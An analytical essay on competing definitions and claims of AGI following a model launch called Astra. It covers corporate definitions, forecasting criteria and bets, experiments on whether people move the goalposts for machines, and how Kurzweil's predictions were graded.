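Later definitions mostly compare AI with people. Some months before Astra, Todd set out the main ones in *Do we already have AGI?* and concluded that AI had met none of them.

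| Definition | What AI must do | Todd's assessment before Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Clearly not reached |
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | Match the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Only the lower level, "emerging" AGI |
| Yoshua Bengio and others, 2025 | Match people on ten cognitive abilities | GPT-5 scored 57 percent |
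| Geoffrey Hinton | Be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Not reached |

Todd explains that breadth and skill are both matters of degree, so any threshold for AGI is partly arbitrary, but the human level is a natural choice. An AI with narrower abilities than a person is still a tool that people use, whereas one that can do nearly everything a person can might act more like an additional worker.

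### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presented the launch claim alongside this definition, although Brockman gave none himself.

The charter's wording is hard to apply because "most" could refer to jobs, hours worked or wages earned. Physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing are also economically valuable, so if they count, a system that works only on a computer has to outperform people at nearly everything else to reach "most". People often read the charter as if it covered only office work, which makes its standard much easier to meet.

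Even for office work, the evidence in September fell well short. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra completed 72.6 percent of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, and 41.4 percent on another test, AutomationBench. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra could work on its own for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80 percent. Few employers would accept even the higher rate. The article also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly, and lost $62,000 in four months.

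The same article also argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, because everyone would recognise the real thing. This argument is much worse, because people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. If everyone had to agree, a few determined sceptics could prevent AGI from ever being recognised.

### The contract with Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. Under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

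The charter's wording was too vague for that purpose. According to documents described in the press in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition has little to do with intelligence. A narrow program that was very good at selling advertisements might meet it, while a far more capable system that its owners gave away would not. The definition is also less precise than the dollar figure suggests, because it depends on the *ability* to generate profits, and somebody would have had to estimate those profits before they were earned.

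In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies needed such a panel because OpenAI was paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one.

Under the present terms, the end dates of OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's licence do not depend on whether AGI has been reached. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive.

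A little over four months before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, the companies dropped the only arrangement that would have required experts to check a claim like his. They said they wanted more certainty, and there is no sign that they were clearing the way for Astra. But the change meant that claiming AGI had far fewer consequences. Under the 2025 terms, a declaration would have started a formal review with a great deal of money at stake, and Brockman would probably have chosen his words differently.

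### The case that AGI came earlier

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, their reason was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate. The first large language models were barely articulate, but he considers them general because people could ask them to do almost anything, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious.

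One objection is that language models are also specialists, trained to predict the next word. Agüera y Arcas answers that this task is special because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. Musser notes that people are different, since someone with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess. But Agüera y Arcas's claim is only about language models, which he says have no clean division between language and reasoning.

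His criterion is close to what Legg's group wanted in 2002, so it is unfair to accuse him of loosening the term. But a system can meet it while doing everything badly. Todd suggests that GPT-2 may already have been general and weak. Hardly anyone who forecast AGI for 2040, and worried about what it would do to jobs, was thinking of a system like GPT-2. If we resolve their forecasts by this criterion, we count them as wrong by two decades, even though they were forecasting a different event.

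In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego went further, arguing in *Nature* that current AI already had human-level general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments.) Their criterion is enough breadth and depth of ability, judged by the evidence we would accept from a person. We credit people with general intelligence without expecting them to be perfect or to know every subject, and Chen and his colleagues see no reason to demand more of a machine.

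This is a good answer to critics who list feats that most people can't manage either. It works less well against Todd's list, which includes finishing tasks that take more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and learning from experience for longer than about a week. Almost all adults can do both. Todd was describing the models of early 2026, so some of his other examples may be out of date. For instance, he wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation, which OpenAI has since concentrated on.

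### The case that it has not come

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, replied to Brockman on the day of the launch. He called the model impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games it played, which he had long argued AI would need to do. But he said that success on ARC-AGI did not prove AGI, that nobody yet knew how robust the new ability was, and that OpenAI had shown the model in advance to enthusiasts but not to sceptics. As a criterion for AGI, he pointed to ten tasks he had published in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

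In January, the commentator Dean Ball had already said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI or came close. Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, objecting that the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. She thought AI still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. But she also wrote that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down", and proposed that forecasters use another milestone, a self-sufficient population of AI systems. To qualify, the systems and their robots would have to be able to keep power stations running, manufacture new chips and copy themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

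Cotra's milestone is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could manage without people. Today's AI clearly falls short of it, which makes it a less ambiguous standard than "most economically valuable work". It would be a much stricter test for AGI, since no human is self-sufficient in this sense, but Cotra offers it as a separate milestone for forecasting whether AI could take over the world. She also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them.

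Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, two researchers who used the term AGI long before the AI companies did, gave Musser different reasons. Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. He says it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. His objection to the amount of data resembles Chollet's old point about skill that comes from training data. But Bach is asking for more than human ability, because a machine that learned as well as a person from the same amount of reading would fail his test.

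Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. He thinks it still lacks a creative spark. A machine that could do everything one capable researcher does, in less time, would meet most of the definitions in Todd's list, but Goertzel was presumably describing only the tasks he had tried it on. His objection depends on its lack of creativity, for which he gave no test.

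In the May 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 suggests a way to tell a justified change of criterion from an excuse, using a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When the orbit of Uranus didn't fit Newton's theory, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe also kept adjusting their theory, but only to fit what they had already seen. Likewise, a critic who revises an idea of intelligence should say what the new idea predicts. Marcus and Chollet meet this standard, since both published tests that a machine could then pass. "Creative spark" does not meet it as it stands. The standard applies equally to people who say AGI is here, and "spiritual concept" doesn't meet it either.

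### What the AGI Society compared

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the research field's conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra's results against the many tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It explained that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

The results were very uneven. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath but 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. OpenAI and others had tested it only on things a model can do at a computer, such as reasoning, browsing, programming, science and office work, but several of the proposed tests require a body. In the coffee test named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The Society also listed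 long-standing benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars.

Even some tests that need only text had no result for Astra itself. The Society could point only to earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. The Society also refused to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a more capable model inside OpenAI had produced it and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. This distinction matters for any definition of AGI that refers to a single system, because a company may have the abilities of a general intelligence spread over several models without any one of them being generally intelligent.

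AGI Society rightly treats these gaps as missing evidence rather than failures, since nobody has given Astra the relevant tests. But whoever announces AGI should have the results of those tests.

### Four tests and an old Atari game

Long before Astra, people had tried to agree on a criterion in advance. The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened in January 2020, and more than 1,800 people have forecast when a system will meet its four conditions.

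| Condition | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner silver medal | Arguably met, though no contest is left to confirm it |
| Score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd sentences, such as WinoGrande | A specialised system did so years ago |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages | Score easily within reach; a limit on training data is in doubt |
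| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, in under 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration by a system that meets the rest |

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT mathematics section in 2023, above the score of about 600 that the SAT condition required. But the condition also required that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Any model trained on most of the internet was probably trained on many more than that, so on a literal reading the best models are disqualified even though they can easily reach the required score.

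*Montezuma's Revenge* came out in 1984, and AI researchers know it as one of the hardest Atari games for programs that learn by trial and error. In most games, random moves soon score a few points, and the program learns to repeat whatever it did. Here the player must climb down ladders, swing on a rope and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring anything, and one slip is fatal. A program that moves at random almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from. The time limit makes this harder. At 60 pictures a second, 100 hours of play comes to

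100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million pictures

DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 of the usual Atari games in 2020, but it learned from billions of frames and could only play Atari games. Metaculus (2023) requires "a single unified software system" that can also explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game, so combining Agent57 with a chatbot would not count.

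Even Agent57's result was hard to judge. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, compared it with a milestone from a 2016 survey, in which researchers had estimated when AI could outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. She thought the milestone had probably been reached but listed four unresolved questions, including whether the human players in the baseline counted as professional testers.

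The Atari game can hold up the whole question because one system must meet all four conditions. This is what Hernández-Orallo called worst-case scoring, where only the weakest result matters. Suppose that by some date each condition has a 90 percent chance of having been demonstrated, independently of the others. The chance that all four have been is only

0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent

In 2020 *Montezuma's Revenge* was a reasonable choice because it tested learning in an unfamiliar world, which conversation and exams do not. By 2026 Astra had learned to play ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. It might well manage *Montezuma's Revenge* too, and it has probably read descriptions of every room. But companies have little reason to demonstrate this on a forty-year-old game that nobody uses to compare their products. The question may remain open because nobody has run the test, rather than because machines aren't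 capable enough.

The forecasts fit this explanation. In mid-2025 the median date on Metaculus was 2 May 2027. By October 2026, after more than a year of very rapid progress, it had moved four months later, to 3 September 2027. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. Forecasters probably moved the date back because time was passing and nobody had met the literal conditions, rather than because Astra had convinced them that AI was further from general ability than they had thought. A trader on a related market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, had bet on "no" for this reason, citing the Atari game and the unified system.

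Metaculus also asks about a stronger "general AI", for which the median in October was 8 November 2030. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies Metaculus's criteria, includes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send pictures and sound. Headlines about when forecasters expect "AGI" can refer to either Metaculus question, and the medians are more than three years apart.

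### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

Marcus and Brundage made their bet on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters' motives.
2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
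3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in The New York Times, without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description or by talking to a non-expert.
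7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robots. Using a completely separate system for each of the ten tasks isn't allowed, though some tailoring is. A panel chosen by both men decides the outcome, and it may count a task as done if AI *could* do it with reasonable resources, perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. That rule avoids the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*, because a company's lack of interest in a task can't by itself make Brundage lose, but it also makes the judges' decision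 much harder.

Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At ten to one, he breaks even only if his chance of winning is at least

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91 percent

These odds show less than they seem to, because both men promised to donate their own stake whoever wins. Each gives away the same amount either way, and the loser only gives up the choice of charity. They also warned readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds, since he would have accepted them even if he thought he had a good chance of losing. Early in 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage only a 17 percent chance of winning, but that forecast is much too old to use now.

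One reader told Marcus that the terms favored him, because tasks 7, 8 and 9 require more than AGI. Few people can write a prize-winning novel, and fewer make a discovery worth a Nobel Prize. Marcus and Brundage themselves count four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as requiring experts, and four as pushing the limits of the most capable people. If anything, this count understates the difficulty, since ordinary adults can't write obituaries for The New York Times and experienced programmers seldom write 10,000 lines without a bug.

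If AGI means AI about as capable as a typical person, or even a typical professional, requiring eight of the ten tasks sets the bar far too high. Probably no living person could do eight. A system that did all four ordinary tasks and both expert ones would still need two of the four at the limit of human ability. Even if it could also formalise proofs, it would need to produce a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery.

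But the two men agreed only that eight successes would be strong *evidence* of generality, not that fewer than eight would show its absence. So if Marcus wins in 2027 because AI has only, say, seven successes, his win will prove very little about AGI. His argument in September was better because he claimed that the score was zero, and a system that couldn't follow a film or a novel would lack something that ordinary adults have.

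It is unclear whether the score really was zero. Marcus gave his own impression on the first day, in a post he called very tentative, and no panel had ruled. Astra's results on ARC Prize's games are some evidence for task 4, though "almost any new video game" covers far more than puzzles on a small grid. AI has produced enormous machine-checked proofs since then, which makes task 10 look much closer. Marcus and Brundage had already made that task easier after Daniel Litt criticised it. The proofs must now rely on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries or can be traced back to them with limited extra reading. AI must also convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different fields, so formalising its own proof of one famous theorem isn't enough.

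Task 9 may cause the most argument. The proofs of autumn 2026 settled questions far more famous than most prize-winning work, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and people disagree about how much of the work the machine did. The judges will have to decide whether such a proof counts as a scientific discovery and how much human help counts as "little". Marcus and Brundage allowed them to take months to decide.

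## Do people move the bar? The experiments

Most of the cases so far became known because they caused an argument, so we can't use them to estimate how often people move the goalposts. People usually don't write about it when somebody quietly accepts that a machine did what they had thought impossible. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads about AI and who reads about something else, then asking everyone the same questions. They show fairly consistently that thinking about AI makes people put more value on things machines can't do. There is much less evidence for the AI effect itself, in which people are supposed to stop valuing what machines can do.

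### AI and trees

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in this when DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. They noticed that people discussing the news often sounded defensive and turned to what AI couldn't yet do. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes how they tested this at Stanford University. They listed ten attributes they thought people share with AI, such as using logic and language, remembering things and sensing temperatures, and ten they thought distinctive to people, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. Two hundred people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

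In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who read about trees did. Santoro and Monin had also predicted that the people who read about AI would rate the shared attributes lower, but they didn't. Santoro told Simmons that people accepted that humans might no longer be the best at logic, but "they didn't say logic is less central to human nature".

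The five studies had 5,111 participants in total. The later experiments tested whether people were merely reacting to something that seemed humanlike, or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and ratings of the distinctive attributes still rose. Reading about trees didn't explain the result either, because some of the comparison groups read nothing. In one experiment, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect.

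Santoro and Monin named their result "the AI effect", but it isn't quite what McCorduck and Tesler described. If people downgrade whatever machines master, the ratings for logic and language should have fallen. The experiment was large enough to notice a big fall. With about 400 people in each group, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting, measured in standard deviations, is roughly

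d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / 400) ≈ 0.2

Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. So people may have downgraded the shared attributes slightly, but probably not by much.

The critics' complaint could still be partly right. Suppose somebody rates all twenty attributes at 5, then reads about AI and raises the ten distinctive ones to 6. The ten shared attributes, including logic, stay at 5, but their share of the total falls from 50 percent to about 45 percent (50/110). If that person judges machines by an average weighted by these ratings, a machine that has only the shared attributes now scores lower. This resembles the driving example, where Ana never denied that the written exam mattered but added a drive across town.

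The experiment asked participants what is essential to being human, not what makes a machine intelligent. Somebody can think that love is essential to being human without thinking that a machine needs it to be intelligent. Tesler believed the two questions were connected, since people define humanity partly by its intelligence, but the experiment doesn't test that connection. Some of the shared attributes were also unlikely to be rated less essential. Thermometers and calculators had long been able to sense temperatures and do computations, so an article about AI gave participants no new reason to change their minds about those abilities.

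Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, had already found something similar. Their preliminary study suggested that a Go champion's defeat by AI had threatened people's belief in human rationality. In three further studies, people reminded of comparisons between humans and machines tended to see qualities such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as areas where humans are superior. The researchers call this compensation. People who lose in one area start to care more about another, and they don't have to deny the loss to do so.

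### A study that did find a downgrade

In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found what Santoro and Monin had expected. They ran three online experiments with 920 people in China and asked about agency, by which psychologists mean the capacity to think and act. Their list of seven abilities included planning, communication and thought.

In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third read nothing. The second experiment left out the group that read nothing. In the final experiment, everyone read about progress in robotics. One group then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to show that they had agency like ours. The other read that it was not enough, because the mechanisms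 behind the behaviour were fundamentally different.

| What people read | Average rating of agency, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1: robots have high agency | 4.65 |
| Experiment 1: nothing | 5.01 |
| Experiment 1: robots have low agency | 5.20 |
| Experiment 2: robots have high agency | 4.85 |
| Experiment 2: robots have low agency | 5.27 |
| Experiment 3: robots' agency is like ours | 4.63 |
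| Experiment 3: robots' agency is not like ours | 4.84 |

In the first experiment, people who read about capable robots scored 0.46 standard deviations lower than those who read nothing, and 0.59 lower than those who read about the Roomba. Santoro and Monin's main experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large.

Xu and colleagues explain the conflict by saying that the earlier studies asked about features, such as detecting sounds, that people had long seen as common to humans and machines. That may be part of the explanation, but Santoro and Monin's list also included logic and language, and "communicating" appears on both lists.

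A more likely reason is that the two teams asked different questions. Xu and colleagues asked which abilities are "more essential for humans versus robots", on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). Somebody who has just learned that ChatGPT is good at planning could reasonably move towards the middle because planning now seems important to robots too, even if they think it matters as much to people as before. All seven averages stayed above the midpoint of 4, so even the people who had read about the most capable robots leaned towards calling agency more essential for humans.

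The evidence that people felt threatened is also fairly weak. In the second experiment, the feeling that machines were blurring the boundary with humans accounted for about a fifth of the drop (0.082 of 0.42 points). The questionnaire measured this "threat" by asking, for example, whether people agreed that robots blur the boundaries between humans and machines, and a person could agree with that without feeling threatened.

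In the third experiment, people who read that robots only appear to have agency, because they work differently inside, rated agency higher than the others did. That text is very close to what McCorduck's critics said ("that's not thinking"). Someone who believes it has no need to downgrade thinking, because they don't think the machine has done any. So people may have two ways to set humans apart from machines, and may use one in place of the other. They can say that the machine doesn't really have the ability, or that the ability was never so important. The difference in ratings was only about 0.23 standard deviations, though, and the scale has the same ambiguity as before.

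People don't always respond to capable machines by emphasising what sets humans apart. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when people attribute a humanlike mind to an AI with social and emotional skills, they can start to see other people, such as employees, as less human. The effect weakened when the AI also had abilities that no human has. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin note that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became famous. Their participants assumed that AI could not have humour or personality. Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use chatbots every day would still feel threatened. It is also unclear what people would emphasise once they thought that AI had those attributes too.

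### Sculptures and labels

The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* is more relevant because it examines the criteria people use to judge work. It first looks at discussions in Reddit art forums and critics' reviews on Artnet, an art website. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, people in both places treated criteria that don't apply to AI as more important and valuable, relative to criteria that do.

This evidence comes from real critics who didn't know they were being studied, but the timing makes it hard to interpret. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the same year as DALL-E 2 and several other image generators, which mattered far more to artists than ChatGPT did. People on art forums were also starting to argue about whether particular pictures were AI-made. Anyone trying to work that out is likely to talk more about what AI can't supply, even if their taste in art hasn't changed.

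The preprint therefore adds a preregistered experiment, for which the researchers published their plan before collecting the data. Some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others saw only human-made sculptures. When judging the human-made work, the first group put more weight than the second on criteria that are less applicable to AI.

This is the clearest demonstration that a few minutes' exposure to AI can change people's criteria. But the sculpture the participants judged was made by a person, so they weren't using the new criteria to deny a machine credit. They may have wanted to protect human art. Or the AI's sculpture may have made them notice that they had always assumed sculptors mean something by their work. Either way, the standard for human artists' work has changed because of what a machine did.

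Other researchers keep the work the same and change only the label. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked the same artwork less when it was labeled AI-made, because they found it less creative and so felt less awe. The effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* found that people rated art lower when it had an AI label, even when they said they couldn't tell it from human art.

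*Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity* varied how novel and how useful products were, and found that the AI label lowered creativity ratings only for the highly useful ones. The drop was largest among people who felt threatened by AI. A general dislike of AI-made products should have lowered ratings for the less useful ones too. A penalty that appears only when AI does well is much more like the AI effect, although this is one study and it concerned creativity rather than intelligence.

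Label experiments don't prove that people move the goalposts, because they compare two groups at one moment and don't require anyone to change their mind. Someone who has always believed that art needs a human maker will rate the picture labeled as AI-made lower, and would have done so in 1957. Their criterion includes who made the work, and it hasn't changed. Many people would likewise pay less for a perfect copy of a famous painting than for the original, without changing their standards.

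The label matters a great deal in deciding whether a milestone was met. Simon didn't specify in his music forecast whether the critics would know that a computer had written the piece. If they react like the people in these experiments, knowing could lead them to fail a piece they would otherwise have passed. A forecast about art or writing should therefore specify whether the judges will know that a computer made the work.

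### Changing standards without defensiveness

People's standards can change without their feeling threatened. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found large shifts in a task where nobody had anything to defend. They showed 21 students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. People also widened their categories to include doubtful cases when clear examples of threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare.

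Machines that do clever things have become more common, so the closer parallel is the fifth of the seven studies, in which blue dots also became more common. The students became stricter and rejected dots they had accepted as blue at the start.

One explanation is that people judge things by comparison with whatever else they have seen. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a theory in which a judgement combines two things, how far along the range an item lies and how it ranks among the others. With equal weights, we can write this as

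J = ½ · (x − min) / (max − min) + ½ · (number of items below x) / (n − 1)

where x is the item's value and n is the number of items. Suppose somebody knows of five programs, with abilities of 0, 10, 20, 40 and 50 on some scale. The program at 40 gets ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.75, or about 0.78. Then four better programs come out, at 60, 80, 90 and 100. The program at 40 can do exactly what it did before, but it now gets ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.375, or about 0.39. It has lost half its score, and human pride had nothing to do with it.

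If this is what happens with AI, trying to be consistent won't prevent it. Levari and colleagues told some students to be consistent and paid some of them for it, but the students' idea of blue shifted anyway. They also point out that a shift isn't always a mistake. A shopper should accept speckled bananas when there are no yellow ones, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. The standard for "impressive for a computer" can reasonably shift, as the shopper's does, and it is reasonable for people to be less impressed by checkers now than in 1960. A forecast's stated criterion has to stay the same, like the definition of assault.

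This effect may not carry over to AI. The dots appeared for half a second each over a single session, whereas opinions about AI have changed over decades, with time for argument. The effect also doesn't always go the same way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most studies of visual search, people become *less* willing to call something a target when targets are rare. Albrecht and Spektor cite research in which people's standards shifted when they judged women's body size but not men's, so existing beliefs seem to matter too. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, which nominates the 2018 paper for replication, describes the effect as robust but recommends collecting new data, ideally from laboratories.

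An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations quite easily. If people are protecting human uniqueness, they should become stricter only about abilities they thought made humans special. If they are just comparing each program with others they know, they should become stricter about everything, including abilities nobody is proud of, such as sorting a list quickly.

### Experts who disagree with themselves

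People also give different answers at different times for no particular reason. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score seven research ideas from 0 to 10, and then to score a second set of seven, typically about three weeks later. Six ideas in each set came from AI, and these differed at least partly between the rounds. The seventh was written by a human and appeared in both rounds, but the researchers weren't told that they would see it again.

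The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the margin of error ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so it may not have risen at all. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what happened. The individual scores moved around much more than the average did. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between the rounds, the researchers' agreement with themselves was only 0.59. The typical error in a single score was 1.585 points, and the smallest change that one could confidently call a real change of opinion was

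1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

That is nearly half the scale. Imagine a judge who would give some AI achievement 6.5 on average, when the pass mark is 6. With errors of this size, and assuming that they follow a bell curve, the judge would fail it about 38 percent of the time. If the same judge ruled twice, the two verdicts would differ with probability

2 × 0.38 × 0.62 ≈ 0.47

If a judge gives a pass one month and a fail the next, an observer would probably suspect the judge of moving the goalposts, even if the judge was only inconsistent. Random errors go in both directions, so they can explain why one person's verdict changed but not why a whole group became stricter.

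The study also estimated how much weight the researchers gave to criteria such as originality, clarity and feasibility in their overall scores, and found no significant change. Their criteria therefore seem to have been fairly stable, even though their scores were unreliable. This counts a little against the idea that people constantly revise their criteria, although three weeks is a short time and no machine passed a famous test during it.

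Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to pick ideas that the researchers would like, and the scores for AI ideas rose by 0.29 points. But the score for the repeated idea rose by more than that, so there was no sign that the AI's ideas had improved. Without the repeated idea, the team would have reported progress. A panel that judges AI every year could likewise score one old result again each time to check whether its own standard had changed.

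### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies asked people before a milestone what would count as success and what it would show, then asked the same people again after a machine succeeded. The experiments with articles compare different people a few minutes after they read one. *Moving the Goal Posts* covers a longer period, but it follows forums and reviews rather than each person's earlier statements. Most of the participants also had no reputation at stake, unlike Dreyfus, Caplan or Marcus, who had taken public positions. Having a record to defend might make people more stubborn or more careful to keep their word.

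The experiments also test almost entirely for people being too strict with machines. An optimist waiting for a milestone has reasons to be too lenient, but none of these studies tested for that. A better study would recruit both optimists and pessimists, and ask them separately about the test and the ability it is meant to measure. It would also need a comparison group whose milestone didn't happen, because people's answers vary even when nothing has changed.

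Such a study would have been cheap to run before the 2025 mathematics olympiad, because the date and the scoring were known in advance. Paul Christiano did the first half on himself in 2022 by writing down how much a gold medal would change his other forecasts. If a few hundred people had done the same and answered a second questionnaire after the contest, we would have learned more about moved goalposts than we can from commentary.

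## Forecasters graded by themselves and by others

Unlike most people in those experiments, public forecasters have a record to defend. A few have graded their own old predictions, and other people have graded many of the same ones, often quite differently.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to get 127, or 86 percent. Luu, who reviews the records of several futurists, notes that people often repeat this figure, and that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis called it "stunning".

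Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, graded ten predictions himself, then recruited volunteers from LessWrong and Reddit for a second opinion. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine of them graded statements from Kurzweil's book on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. According to a companion post, each volunteer graded the statements in a different random order. A separate group from Youtopia, a volunteering site, did the same grading.

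| Judge | Number of predictions | Percent judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 | 94 |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86 |
| Armstrong | 10, chosen at random | 50 |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42 |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30 |

The nine volunteers judged 46 percent of the statements false or weakly false, and the Youtopia group 57 percent.

Even the number of predictions is a matter of judgement. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces an earlier count by Kurzweil, who found 108 predictions in the same book. The book predicts, for example, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer split this into two predictions and graded the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one right out of two. Splitting can also lower his score. If three statements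 depend on a fourth that is false, a volunteer may count four failures where Kurzweil would count one.

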